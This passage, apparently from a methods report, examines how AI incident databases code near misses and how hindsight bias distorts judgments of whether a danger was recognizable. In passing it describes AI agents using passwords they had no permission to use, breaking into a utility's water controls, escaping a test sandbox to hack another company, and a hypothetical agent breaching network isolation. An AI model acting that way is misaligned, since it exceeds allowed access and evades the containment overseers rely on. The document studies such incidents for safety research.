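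The officials' labels separated important cables from ordinary ones well when the researchers mixed the two in equal numbers, but performance depended heavily on how many ordinary cables were in the pile. The same problem affects anyone who tests recognizability by comparing a few famous near misses with a few dull incidents. The famous ones will seem to stand out, although they might not have stood out among the thousands of reports that people actually had in front of them.

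Probably no observer at the time could have recognized some of what the model missed. For example, it gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified administrative cable about reviewing a policy against hiring gay people. Historians now see that cable as part of an important moment in gay rights history, largely because of what came later.

The model may have done better than the table suggests. Of its 173 wrong flags, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had flagged correctly, and the historians may have picked one of several cables on each subject. Counting those 83 as right would raise its share of correct flags to 55 percent. The officials' score is also a rough proxy, because two historians chose the labels and their weights decades later, and officials mark cables secret for reasons other than importance.

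The larger difficulty in applying the study to AI incidents is that importance differs from danger. An event can gain or lose historical importance after it is over, while the chance that it would end in catastrophe stays fixed, even if estimates of that chance change. If historians of AI someday describe the utility's login as the first time an agent broke into a town's water controls, the login will have become historic but no more dangerous. Contemporaries may therefore be better at recognizing danger than at predicting history. The study is still good evidence that the labels people attach at the time miss a great deal, and that a flag picked out afterwards is weak evidence unless the flags that led nowhere are counted too.

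### Later outcomes as evidence

The philosopher Brian Hedden disputes much of the case so far for coders keeping later knowledge out of judgments about whether a danger was recognizable. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, he argues that outcomes are evidence, and that a person who learns an outcome should often become more confident that the earlier evidence pointed to it. If he is right, some of what psychologists call bias is ordinary learning.

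Updating on outcomes is clearly right for the question of danger. Suppose an analyst doesn't know whether the system at the utility was fragile, with an escalation probability of 0.2, or robust, with an escalation probability of 0.01. With even odds between the two, the estimate as of October 2024 is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.105.

Later, a comparable event at another utility with the same type of system escalates. Fragile systems produce far more escalations, so the probability that the system is fragile rises to

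(0.5 × 0.2) / 0.105 ≈ 0.95,

and the estimate for the original event rises to about 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.19. If the later event had ended harmlessly, the estimate would have fallen, but only to about 0.095.

| What the analyst learns later | Probability that the system is fragile | Escalation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.105 |
| One comparable event escalated | 0.95 | 0.191 |
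| One comparable event ended harmlessly | 0.45 | 0.095 |
| One escalated and ten ended harmlessly | 0.70 | 0.144 |

One escalation nearly doubles the estimate, while halving it takes about six harmless events. This asymmetry is correct, but it makes the estimate sensitive to missing data. Harmless events rarely make the news, so an analyst may hear about the escalation but not the ten harmless logins, and would then estimate 0.19 when the correct figure is about 0.14.

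The estimate should also move less if the later event is only partly comparable. For example, if there is an even chance that the two utilities have the same type of system, and the later event is irrelevant if they don't, the updated estimate is halfway between 0.105 and 0.191, or about 0.15.

The updated probability of 0.19 is the better measure of whether the event was dangerous, and the original 0.105 is the better measure of whether the danger was recognizable at the time. If "dangerous" means a probability of at least 0.001, both figures exceed the threshold, so the event was both dangerous and recognizable, and the later accident changes neither entry. If the threshold is 0.15, the event was dangerous on the best current evidence, but an observer in 2024 would have been right to leave it out.

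Hedden's argument goes further, because the analyst may not know that 0.105 was the right estimate in 2024. The people involved may have known more than the analyst does, just as the defendant in a negligence case may know more than a juror. In one of Hedden's examples, a derailment is some evidence that a long-time railroad employee had seen signs of trouble that a briefing couldn't convey to a juror. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a forum post, similarly argues that once an event happens, people who trust their own judgment but aren't sure what they thought beforehand should raise their estimate of how strongly they expected it.

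Hedden also argues that knowing the outcome can help an analyst judge what the old evidence supported, even when the analyst has all of it, because people can misread evidence. For example, a researcher might have data on a chemical and a rare cancer but not remember which of two formulas to use. One gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the researcher should favor the first formula and conclude that the data had pointed to cancer all along.

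Hedden's argument is sound, so a coder shouldn't treat every upward revision as a bias. But it gives less support for revising upward after a near miss than after an accident. By Hedden's reasoning, a near miss's harmless ending slightly lowers the chance that the evidence at the time pointed to catastrophe. Only a similar later accident raises that chance. Hedden also concedes that people may adjust too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

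In the cancer example, the researcher can go back and check the formula. An analyst who thinks, after a later accident, that the 2024 evidence was stronger than it first seemed should also be able to point to the sentence or number that people misread. If the analyst can do so, the revised judgment rests on evidence from 2024, and the accident only helped to find it. Otherwise, the analyst may still adjust the judgment slightly for possible misreading, but has no good basis for a large change.

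*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) finds that courts occasionally accept an outcome as relevant to how likely it was beforehand, but have no systematic way of deciding when to do so.

### Dangers that only insiders could recognize

The hardest cases are ones where the best evidence was private and still is. Suppose the company that built the utility's agent ran 100 tests in August 2024 in which the agent came across a password it had no permission to use, and the agent used it in 30 of them. The company didn't publish the results or tell its customers. The company could then have recognized the danger, and perhaps some of its staff did, but the utility and the public could not. An analyst in 2026 who has never heard of the tests can't tell this case from one in which nobody ran any.

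A later accident can properly shift the analyst's view of what might be in the company's files. Suppose that tests of this sort would have turned up a warning for 30 percent of fragile systems and 5 percent of robust ones. Using the even odds from before, the probability that the company had such a warning is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175.

After a comparable event escalates, the probability that the developer's tests found something rises to about 0.29. This is a legitimate use of hindsight, and it justifies asking the company for its records, but not writing "recognizable to the developer", because on these figures the tests probably found nothing.

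The analyst should therefore enter "unknown" for the developer and make a separate entry for the public standard, which they can check. Entering "no" would reward companies for withholding their results. It would also distort the database, because internal records tend to become public through lawsuits and official inquiries, which usually follow serious harm. What insiders knew about near misses mostly stays hidden, so a coder who takes a lack of records to mean that insiders didn't know will conclude that near misses were harder to recognize than accidents.

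Records that become public can be selective. A former employee who leaks a prescient memo has no reason to include 40 others about problems that never occurred, and without them nobody can tell how much the prescient one stood out. Interviews may be biased too. Ikani and colleagues expect analysts to understate their surprise, since surprise suggests professional failure, and decision makers to exaggerate theirs, since it excuses their inaction.

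In a large company, different people may each hold part of the evidence. If one team knew that the agent used stray passwords and another knew that customers were connecting it to industrial equipment, the company had everything it needed to recognize the danger, but possibly no single employee did. When setting the standard, the coder has to decide whether a competent observer gets both teams' files. The coder has to do this before reading the files, because someone who already knows how the two facts combine will find it hard to imagine a reason for the observer to have only one of them.

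## How AI incident databases record harm that did not happen

In San Francisco on December 14, 2016, a Volvo that Uber had equipped to drive itself ran a red light. *Uber's Self-Driving Car Runs Red Light in San Francisco* (WIRED, 2016) describes a video, apparently shot from a taxi, in which the car crossed the intersection about three seconds after the light changed, as a pedestrian was stepping into the crosswalk. The article mentions no injury. A day later, *Uber's Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco* (Worland, 2016) quoted Uber's explanation that the incident was "due to human error". Uber suspended the person who it said had been driving.

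About ten weeks later, a New York Times report contradicted the explanation. *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights* (Morris, 2017) summarized the report, which relied on two anonymous employees and internal documents. According to the report, the cars' mapping software was at fault and had missed at least six red lights.

The event is now Incident 8 in the AIID. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses it as its example of near harm. A coder who wants to judge what people could have known in December 2016 will probably start from the AIID's record, which combines articles from before and after Uber's account was discredited.

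### From a news report to an incident

The AIID's current rules date from October 2026, long after Incident 8 entered the database, but applying them to the event shows where an editor has to make a judgment. An editor first enters each source as a report, with its full text, publication date and download date. The editor then creates or updates an incident, which has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the developer, deployer, affected parties and systems involved. Editors must preserve the wording of a report, but they write the incident fields themselves.

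Before creating an incident, editors ask the five questions in the table. The answers for Incident 8 depend on when the editor asks.

| Question | December 15, 2016 | February 26, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Yes, on video | Yes |
| Can the editor identify an AI system? | Yes, Uber's self-driving system | Yes |
| Did the AI help cause the event? | No, according to Uber | Yes, according to employees and internal documents |
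| Was there harm or credible near harm? | Arguably, because of the pedestrian | Arguably, for the same reason |
| Is the evidence adequate? | For the red light, but not for the AI's role | Yes |

An editor who believed Uber in December would have left the event out, because a human driver running a red light isn't an AI incident. By late February, there was evidence that qualified it for inclusion. Using that evidence is proper because the third question is about what actually happened. But it doesn't show that an outsider could have blamed the software on December 15.

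The public learned more within a week. On December 20, Korosec (2016) reported in *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Could Be a Threat to Bicyclists* that people had filmed Uber's test cars running red lights and that the company had admitted its cars had problems crossing bike lanes. A coder who sets the judgment date at December 20 therefore has a better case for calling a software danger recognizable than one who sets it five days earlier.

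The fourth question is easier to answer because Atherton and McGregor have a separate convention for automated driving. They ordinarily treat an "unsafe maneuver" as an incident, along with collisions and blocked traffic, so an editor could include Incident 8 without deciding how close the car came to the pedestrian.

The basic fields in the AI Incident Database don't mark an incident as a near miss, and one field covers both harmed and nearly harmed parties. The public page for Incident 8, *Uber Autonomous Cars Running Red Lights*, says that Uber's system allegedly "harmed Pedestrians and Motorists", probably because the site generates that sentence from the combined field. The description is 17 words long and doesn't mention the pedestrian. A coder has to open the reports to find out that this was a near miss.

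### Where later knowledge gets in

The incident date, the obvious starting point for a coder who needs a judgment date, can be wrong. Incident 8 is dated August 15, 2014, more than two years before the car ran the light. Under the current rules the date should be December 14, 2016, because editors use the date of the event if they can establish it. Otherwise they use another date, such as that of the first harm, a lawsuit or the first public report. If a coder used the 2014 date and discarded everything written after it, no reports would be left.

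Later knowledge also enters the record through its sources. Editors build each new incident record on a baseline report. Atherton and McGregor prefer the source that best establishes the event, such as an official investigation, and choose the earliest free one only if the candidates are about equally good. This makes the record more accurate, but an investigation usually comes late, when investigators already know which details turned out to matter.

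The AIID adds later reports to the same incident if they concern the same event. Incident 8 has nine reports, three from 2016 and six from 2017, after Uber's explanation had failed. A coder judging the event as of December 2016 would have to ignore those six. Each report keeps its own publication date, so the coder can separate them, but the dates are not fully reliable because websites sometimes revise articles. Morris, for example, promised to update the story with any response from Uber.

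Editors may also rewrite the description if new information changes the essential event, the harm or the AI's role, as the discovery that software had missed the light clearly does. Atherton and McGregor let editors add a dated note about such a development, or about a long gap between an event and its entry in the database, but do not require one. Each incident page links to a history of the record, which may help a researcher recover the earlier wording.

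The later parts of the guide, on automated tools and research use, deal with some of these problems. Atherton and McGregor require editors who use AI tools to open the original source and check every date and quotation. They warn researchers that an event, its discovery and its publication can be years apart, and that a product may have changed a great deal while keeping its name. In the same part of the guide, they advise distinguishing what people knew at each stage to avoid hindsight bias. But none of the 12 items on the final publishing checklist covers this advice, and the incident form has no field for it. An editor can therefore follow every required step and still publish a record that doesn't separate what people knew in December from what they learned in February.

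The website adds another source of hindsight. Below Incident 8, it lists similar incidents, which software selects by comparing their texts. One is the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Anyone who opens the page to code the red-light incident may read about the death before deciding on a code.

The crash should change the coder's estimate only to the extent that the two failures were alike. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, attributes the Arizona death to a model that struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, whereas the 2016 failure was in the mapping software. The crash is therefore weak evidence about how often Uber's cars ran red lights. If the 2016 software had the same weakness with jaywalkers, the crash may be better evidence about whether the car in 2016 would have braked if the pedestrian had taken another step.

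Hindsight can even determine which old events are in the database, because anyone can submit a report at any time. If a newspaper had covered the water utility's login in 2024, probably nobody would have submitted the article then, but a reader might well submit it in 2026 because the login resembles the Hugging Face hack. The AIID would then have an accurate record of the login but no records of equally dangerous events that don't resemble anything famous.

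### CSET's first near-miss field

CSET has tried twice to add the near-miss information that the AIID's own fields lack. It created its first set of categories in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. One field recorded whether each incident had caused harm or was a near miss. According to AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, coders marked 41 incidents as "harm caused", 15 as "near miss" and 44 as "unclear".

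Coders had more trouble with the near-miss question than with others that sound at least as hard, such as whether the outcome was deliberate, which they marked "unclear" for 24 incidents, and how severe the harm was, which they marked "unclear" for 16. Part of the reason may be that the near-miss field had no option for "neither". When a system behaves badly without hurting or endangering anyone, the incident is neither harm nor a near miss, so a careful coder might well choose "unclear" even if the facts are clear.

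Because 44 of the 100 incidents are unclear, the 15 near misses can't support an estimate of how common near misses are, even within this set. Leaving out the unclear cases gives a share of 27 percent, but the true share could be anywhere from 15 percent, if none of them were near misses, to 59 percent, if all of them were.

The severity scale caused a different problem, because most of its grades combined harm that happened with harm that nearly happened. "Severe" applied if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", and "critical" applied if many people were killed or almost killed. A car that killed one pedestrian and a car that barely missed one could both be graded "severe". Another field recorded whether anyone had died, so a reader could tell those two cases apart, but no field recorded whether anyone had been injured.

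The published counts are also inconsistent. Any incident that killed somebody should be graded at least "severe". Eight of the 100 incidents involved deaths, but only six are graded "severe", and the counts listed for the other grades allow at most one "critical" incident. So at least one fatal incident must be graded lower or marked "unclear". The number of errors is small, but deaths should be the easiest cases to grade.

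### CSET's second version

CSET's second version distinguishes three situations. In a harm event, harm definitely occurred. In a harm issue, harm didn't occur but reasonably could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which the potential for harm was imminent and only "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention" prevented the harm.

CSET uses the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light to distinguish harm events, near misses and issues. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, it is a near miss. If nobody is near the intersection, it is only an issue, meaning that the same failure could plausibly hurt somebody another time.

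This is an improvement because a coder no longer has to enter "unclear" when a system failed without endangering anybody. But the categories still depend heavily on who happened to be nearby. A car that runs 100 red lights at empty intersections produces no near misses, although it is more dangerous than a car that runs one light and narrowly misses a cyclist. A forecaster who wants to know how dangerous the car is needs to look at issues as well as near misses.

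The near-miss category also covers only tangible harm, meaning injury, financial loss or physical damage. CSET did not separate events from issues for intangible harms such as misinformation and discrimination, because the line was less clear and the AIID's reports often lacked the necessary detail. If election officials get a fabricated video taken down before it spreads, this version has no near-miss code for it.

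Coders no longer chose a harm level in one step. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* lists separate questions on whether tangible harm occurred or was imminent, whether an AI system was involved, whether its behavior led to the outcome, and whether a specific person or thing was affected. Coders chose the overall harm level only after answering these questions. If two coders disagree about the level, someone can trace the disagreement to a particular answer.

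Hindsight can directly affect the answers to one of the questions. Coders had to assess whether the incident occurred in a domain where "we could expect harm to occur", but they weren't told whose expectations counted or as of what date. A coder in 2024 would naturally use 2024 expectations. The list has fields for the date of the incident and whether that date is an estimate, but none for the date of the coding or the reports the coder had read.

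CSET applied the second version to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and has since stopped. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with these codes in a database of more than 750. CSET did not code the PocketOS deletion or the other AI agent incidents of 2026, which happened after it stopped. Automated labels, such as the severity scores from 1 to 5 in the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, now cover some of the incidents that CSET did not code.

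### What "known" and "potential" mean

Another set of categories in the AIID, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), uses the labels "known" and "potential". AI Incident Database's *GMF* explains that these labels show how certain the coder is about the AI system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of its failure. "Known" means almost certain, and "potential" means probable. "Potential" therefore doesn't mark near misses, though a forecaster could easily take it to mean harm that might have happened. For example, an incident that killed several people can have a "potential" technical failure if nobody has published the cause.

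The counts reflect what journalists usually report. Autonomous driving, the most common known goal, applies to 37 incidents, while no potential goal applies to more than one. Coders were much less sure about the technology involved. They listed a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used for images, as known in 47 incidents and potential in another 39.

GMF lets coders attach the report passage that supports each label and a comment explaining the choice. Coders of near misses could do the same. If CSET's coders had done this for near misses, a reader could check whether the passage came from an article written at the time or after a later accident.

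Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels in 2024. The AIID still hosts the scheme, but it doesn't cover Incident 8. A coder applying the scheme to that incident in December 2016 would have had little basis for naming a technical failure. By the end of February 2017, the coder could have entered a failure of the mapping software, probably as "potential", because the evidence came from a leak.

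### How much coders disagree

Two people independently coded each incident in CSET's second version, others reviewed their work, and a random selection got a further check before publication. The AIID's page for the first version describes the same procedure, but the passage refers to the second version, so it isn't clear whether two people also coded the original 100 incidents.

CSET found that its coders agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish soccer club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would say this only disappointed the fans, while others would argue that it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress, which counts as harm.

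To reduce such disagreements, CSET added questions about the setting of an incident, such as whether it took place during a test. Paeth and colleagues report that these questions reduced the variation between coders but didn't eliminate it, partly because coders had different cultural and personal experiences. At least one question may have added to the confusion because its published definition contradicts itself. For tests by developers in *operational* conditions, the correct answer is first given as "yes" if the conditions were *controlled*, and a few sentences later as "no" in the same case. This looks like a copying error, but it affects events like Incident 8.

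Neither CSET's report nor Paeth and colleagues give an agreement statistic for the near-miss field. Someone could probably calculate one, because the AI Incident Database hosts individual coders' answers as separate sets, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. The timing of those answers would need checking first, since answers from after the review would overstate how well the coders agreed on their own.

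A simple percentage would also be misleading. Suppose that two coders read 200 incidents, each labels 30 of them as near misses, and they agree on 15 of those. They then agree on 170 of the 200 incidents, or 85 percent, because most incidents are obviously not near misses. But two coders who assigned their 30 labels at random would agree on about 74.5 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is

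(0.85 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.41.

In this invented example, at least one of the two coders would send 45 incidents to a forecaster, but both would send only 15 of those, or a third. For near misses, that share is more useful than the 85 percent.

### Incident 8 under both versions

The AIID lists both CSET versions as applied to Incident 8, but its public page shows no near-miss code from either, and for the second it shows only the incident's number. The table gives the answers a coder would probably reach by applying the definitions to the news reports.

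| Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a near miss? | Yes | Yes if only luck kept the car from hitting the pedestrian, otherwise an issue |
| How severe was it? | "Severe" if the pedestrian could have died, "moderate" if the coder imagines a lesser injury | No severity grade |
| Did the AI's behavior lead to the outcome, as of December 15, 2016? | No separate question | No, according to Uber |
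| The same question, as of February 26, 2017 | No separate question | Yes |

The versions differ most clearly on severity. Under the first version, Incident 8 could get the same grade as the Arizona crash, although the pedestrian in Incident 8 walked away and the one in Arizona died. The second version avoids this by recording the numbers of dead and injured, which for Incident 8 are both zero on the available evidence.

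For near misses, the second version is stricter and harder to apply. WIRED reports that the pedestrian was stepping into the crosswalk, but not how far away the car was or whether the pedestrian had to stop. One coder could reasonably decide that the car would have hit the pedestrian if they had stepped out earlier, and another could find too little evidence to code the event as more than an issue. The video might settle the matter. A coder who has just read about the Arizona crash will probably find a collision easier to imagine, even though that crash can't show how close this car came to the pedestrian.

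The record also counts the software's failures at six or more lights as a single incident. Some of those failures may have been near misses, and others may have happened at empty intersections. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a repeated failure is one incident or many among the field's open problems. Counting each missed light separately would multiply the denominator by six or more in an estimate of how often such failures end in a collision.

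The coding differs even on whether Uber was still testing the car. The machine-assigned MIT labels on the AIID's page place the failure after deployment, while AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, puts the same incident under development and evaluation. Both classifications are defensible, since Uber was testing on public streets and announced on the day of the incident that it would take passengers.

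### Hazards in the OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor sorts events into incidents and hazards and publishes a short AI-generated reason for each label, so readers can find any step that seems wrong. In May 2026 it covered crashes in Texas involving robotaxis run by Avride, a self-driving car company. OECD's *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* (2026) labels the crashes an incident because they caused property damage and a minor injury. The published reason cites an investigation by the US road safety regulator as confirmation that the AI system was involved, although opening an investigation doesn't establish a cause.

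The monitor labels events as incidents or hazards and has no separate label for near misses. An earlier OECD paper, *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, included a figure contrasting incidents, hazards and near misses. The OECD's later definition of an incident requires harm, so a near miss should be labelled a hazard, the same label given to a general warning about a technology.

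This makes it difficult to combine data from different collections. The table applies three sets of rules to CSET's red-light example.

| What happens when the car runs the light | AIID | CSET, second version | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hits a pedestrian | Incident | Harm event | Incident |
| The pedestrian jumps clear | Incident (near harm) | Near miss | Hazard |
| Nobody is near | Ordinarily an incident, as an unsafe maneuver | Issue | Hazard |

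Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AI Incident Database (AIID) would bring its "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the AIID's October 2026 guide still uses "issue". Renaming the category would not align the two systems, because a narrow escape is an incident in the AIID and a hazard under the OECD definition. A researcher who combined the two sets of records by matching issues with hazards and incidents with incidents would count some narrow escapes as harm and others as warnings.

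### Near misses that the press doesn't report

Before anyone can code a near miss, somebody has to notice it and make it public. The AIID depends mainly on journalists for this. In 2023, CSET found that more than 99 percent of the AIID's reports were in English, and that the database probably had too many newsworthy harms and too few incidents from before deployment. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analyzed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, between one and 58 per incident. A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had contributed only one. The collection therefore also reflects what those few people were looking for.

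These effects are probably stronger for near misses than for harm. An injured person may complain, sue or call a reporter, but somebody who was nearly injured often doesn't know it. The public learned of the red light in December 2016 because a taxi happened to have a camera, and it learned the extent of the problem because employees leaked documents. Official records might have helped, but Uber had not applied for a California testing permit. WIRED noted that this probably freed the company from publicly reporting crashes and "disengagements", when a human operator takes over from the software to keep the car safe.

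Suppose 100 AI failures hurt somebody in a given year and 1,000 nearly do. If journalists report 80 percent of the harmful failures and 5 percent of the near misses, the database records 80 harm events and 50 near misses. Near misses then look rarer than harm, although they were ten times as common. The share of near misses that journalists report can also rise after a famous accident, when they start looking for similar stories, and that would distort trends.

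Companies could fill some of the gaps. Since the start of 2023, the AIID's editors have marked reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident. Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents. A company has even less reason to respond to a near miss, because there may be no victim demanding an answer.

### Failures inside testing

Atherton and McGregor add a filter that matters particularly for the most advanced models. They presume that benchmark failures and model errors don't qualify for the AIID if they "remain inside testing" and have no consequential use. They apply a similar presumption to security demonstrations that neither harm nor endanger anyone outside. Without these rules, the AIID would have to include thousands of wrong test answers, most of which endangered nobody.

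Developers look for dangerous behavior in tests, and some of what they find may come close to real harm. Suppose an AI agent in an isolated test network finds a flaw in the isolation and begins to contact an outside server. If it succeeds and breaks into another company's computers, as in the Hugging Face hack, the event clearly belongs in the AIID. If the network's own monitor blocks the connection, the event probably stays out, both because it never left testing and because a built-in safeguard worked. If a technician happens to unplug the cable, an editor could still include the event once the developer had published what happened, since the rule against including test events is only a presumption and gives way to a documented case of near harm.

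A forecaster who wants to know how often such attempts become escapes needs all three cases, but the AIID probably contains mainly the first. CSET's second version offered a reasonable compromise by asking whether an event was a test, who ran it, and whether the conditions were controlled or operational, so users could include or exclude tests. Those questions don't help with tests that never enter the database, and CSET's coders no longer answer them for new incidents.

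## Ways to test whether a danger was recognizable

Incident databases rarely separate what people knew at the time from what they learned later, so a coder who wants to know whether a danger was recognizable has to go back to the original documents. Some of these are much better evidence than others. Even with good documents, the coder still knows the outcome. The most direct way to find out how much this affects the coder's judgment is to have other people judge the same event without knowing how it turned out.

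### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence is a forecast or risk assessment written before the event, because the event can't have influenced it. Suppose a consultant told the water utility in March 2024 that an AI agent with access to old files could reach the dosing controls. That warning would show that at least one person with the consultant's information could identify the danger at the time. But advisers sometimes list every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits. If the report names 80 dangers in the same cautious wording and ranks none of them, it shows that somebody could imagine this one, but not that anybody took it seriously.

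Messages sent during the event can prove that a particular person noticed something at a particular time, which a forecast can't. An automatic alert proves less, because it may have gone unread. A lack of messages is weak evidence that nobody recognized the danger, since employees may have avoided putting their concerns in writing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Employees who understand this may phone a colleague instead of emailing.

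Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's new AI law gives some actors a reason not to report incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. It also recommends that they try out safe harbors, which protect companies from some legal consequences when they report early and candidly.

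The response in the first days ranks third. Expensive actions are more convincing than words, so if the utility had shut down all its AI agents the next morning, that would be good evidence that somebody saw a serious danger. But people may respond to a symptom without understanding its cause, or respond strongly because the event is embarrassing. By then, they also know part of the outcome.

Later recollections are the weakest evidence. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, shortly after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Herbert-Voss recalled working there on what happens when models become good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure they use. The recollection may well be accurate, and it suggests which old documents to ask for. But Herbert-Voss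 said this after the hack and now runs a security company, and the students who misremembered their Nixon forecasts were probably sincere too. A memo written during that work would be much stronger evidence.

This ranking applies only when the documents are equally clear. A specific email from the night of the event is stronger evidence than a vague forecast from the year before.

### The dated-file procedure

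People can't reliably subtract what they have learned since, so this procedure gives the earlier and later information to different coders.

1. Fix the judgment date and the observer before anyone opens the file. For the utility, this could be the morning after the login and a specialist in industrial control systems who has the utility's own records.
2. Have someone who won't do any coding build a dated file, which contains nothing written after the judgment date.
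3. Mix in comparable events that nobody considers remarkable. For each event of interest, the builder could take the next three reports on AI agents from the same month.
4. Ask one group of coders to rate the escalation probability of every event from the dated files, with a short reason for each rating.
5. Ask a second group to rate the same events from the full files, which include everything learned since.
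6. Compare the two sets of ratings event by event, using a threshold for "near miss" that the researchers chose in advance.

Researchers should assign coders to the two groups at random. Otherwise the full-file group might give higher ratings because it contains more pessimists. A single group could rate the dated file first and then the full file, which would require fewer coders, but people tend to stay close to their first rating. A coder whose first estimate is one in 10,000 may not raise it enough when the full file justifies one in 100. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* (Meguerdichian, Trottier and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem among people who review medical training exercises.

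In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, it covers near misses that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of an incident. That wording doesn't specify whose foresight counts, so a coder who applies it has to choose the observer.

Building the dated file is difficult because pages can be updated after their headline date. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement about the Hugging Face hack on July 21, but the page now opens with updates from July 28, July 29 and August 26. Someone who sorts pages by headline date would give the coders information added up to five weeks later. Using an archived copy from the judgment date avoids this.

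Some documents also have two relevant dates, when they were written and when they became public. An email written in October 2024 and made public through a lawsuit in 2026 belongs in the file for an observer inside the utility, but not in the file for one who has only public information.

Whoever assembles the case files knows how each incident turned out and may choose documents accordingly. Meguerdichian and colleagues warn that reviewers may pick the moments of a video that support their own view. It is safer to include every document that meets a written rule and to search equally hard for material on the unremarkable events. If the file on a famous incident runs to 90 pages and the others to three, coders will guess which one matters.

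The most serious weakness of a dated file is that it removes later documents but not the coder's memories. A coder in late 2026 has almost certainly heard of the Hugging Face hack, and will think of it when reading that an AI agent used somebody else's password. Ratings from dated files may therefore contain some hindsight, which would make the comparison understate the bias. Changing names and places helps a little. Researchers can also ask coders afterwards which events they recognized, and analyze those events separately.

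A better solution for new incidents is to rate each one within a few days, lock the rating, and have other coders rate it again two years later. The first coders can't know about later accidents. This would take years to produce results, but it takes little effort to start.

### What to record

The answers don't fit in a single "near miss" column because they concern different questions and change at different times. The table shows how an analyst could record the water utility's login, using the invented figures from earlier.

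| Field | Entry | Uses information up to | Judged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | None | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Danger as now understood | Escalation probability about 0.004 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Recognizable to the duty manager, from the note | No | October 2024 | October 2026 |
| Recognizable to a specialist who has the controller's manual | Yes | October 2024 | October 2026 |
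| Recognized by anyone | Unknown | October 2024 | October 2026 |

If a second teardown in 2027 shows that the controller did check commands after all, the analyst can lower the 0.004 and leave the recognizability fields unchanged. If somebody finds an operator's email from 2024, only the last entry has to change, unless the email also shows that the duty manager knew more than was in the note.

### A worked example

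Suppose researchers run the procedure on 60 events, 15 of which resemble a later, worse accident. Coders with dated files rate 12 of the 60 events (20 percent) as near misses of catastrophe. Coders with full files, asked how dangerous the events were, rate 27 (45 percent) that way, a difference of 25 percentage points.

The difference between codings based on the full files and codings based on the early documents reflects both learning and hindsight bias. The full files contain equipment tests, complete logs and admissions by companies, and some of the events really were more dangerous than the early documents suggested. But the coders with full files have also read about later accidents that may have little to do with these events.

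The two groups answered different questions. One judged the danger on the evidence of the time, and the other judged it on the evidence available now. To separate bias from learning, the researchers need the full-file coders to answer both questions:

- Given everything known today, how likely was this event to end in catastrophe?
- What probability should the stated observer have given on the judgment date, using only the information available then?

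Suppose the full-file coders' answers to the second question put 18 events above the threshold.

| | Resemble a later accident (15) | Do not (45) | All (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated file | 5 (33%) | 7 (16%) | 12 (20%) |
| Full file, as of the judgment date | 10 (67%) | 8 (18%) | 18 (30%) |
| Full file, as understood now | 13 (87%) | 14 (31%) | 27 (45%) |

In the first two rows, coders answered the same question about the same evidence from the time, so the 10-point difference between the rows is the best estimate of hindsight bias. Nearly all of it comes from the 15 events that resemble a later accident. Those events did stand out somewhat at the time, since coders with dated files flagged them about twice as often as the rest, but coders with full files flagged them almost four times as often as the rest.

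The full-file coders themselves attributed the other 15 points to later knowledge. Some of that difference may still be error, for example if a coder assumed a 2024 agent had the abilities of a 2026 agent. Each coder can name the document that changed the rating, and a reviewer can check whether it concerns the agent, access and equipment involved in the event. A teardown of the same controller meets that test, while news about another company's agent usually doesn't.

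Even the 10 points may not be entirely bias because, by Hedden's argument, some of the coders who saw the full file may have read the old evidence more accurately.

Sixty events is also a small sample. If 16 events change from "no" to "yes" between the first row and the last, and one changes the other way, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 25-point gap runs from about 13 to 37 points. The interval for the 10-point gap, with eight changes one way and two the other, runs from about zero to 20 points. Researchers would need several times as many events to measure the bias and not just the total gap.

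### Remedies

Telling coders to ignore what happened later is the easiest remedy, but it mostly doesn't work. In Fischhoff's second experiment, participants who tried to ignore the outcome showed nearly as large a shift as those without that instruction. Clear wording helps somewhat, since some people answer from today's standpoint only because nobody asked them for the earlier one. Making reviewers aware of the bias is sensible. Meguerdichian and colleagues recommend it for medical debriefings, but they didn't test whether it changes anyone's judgment.

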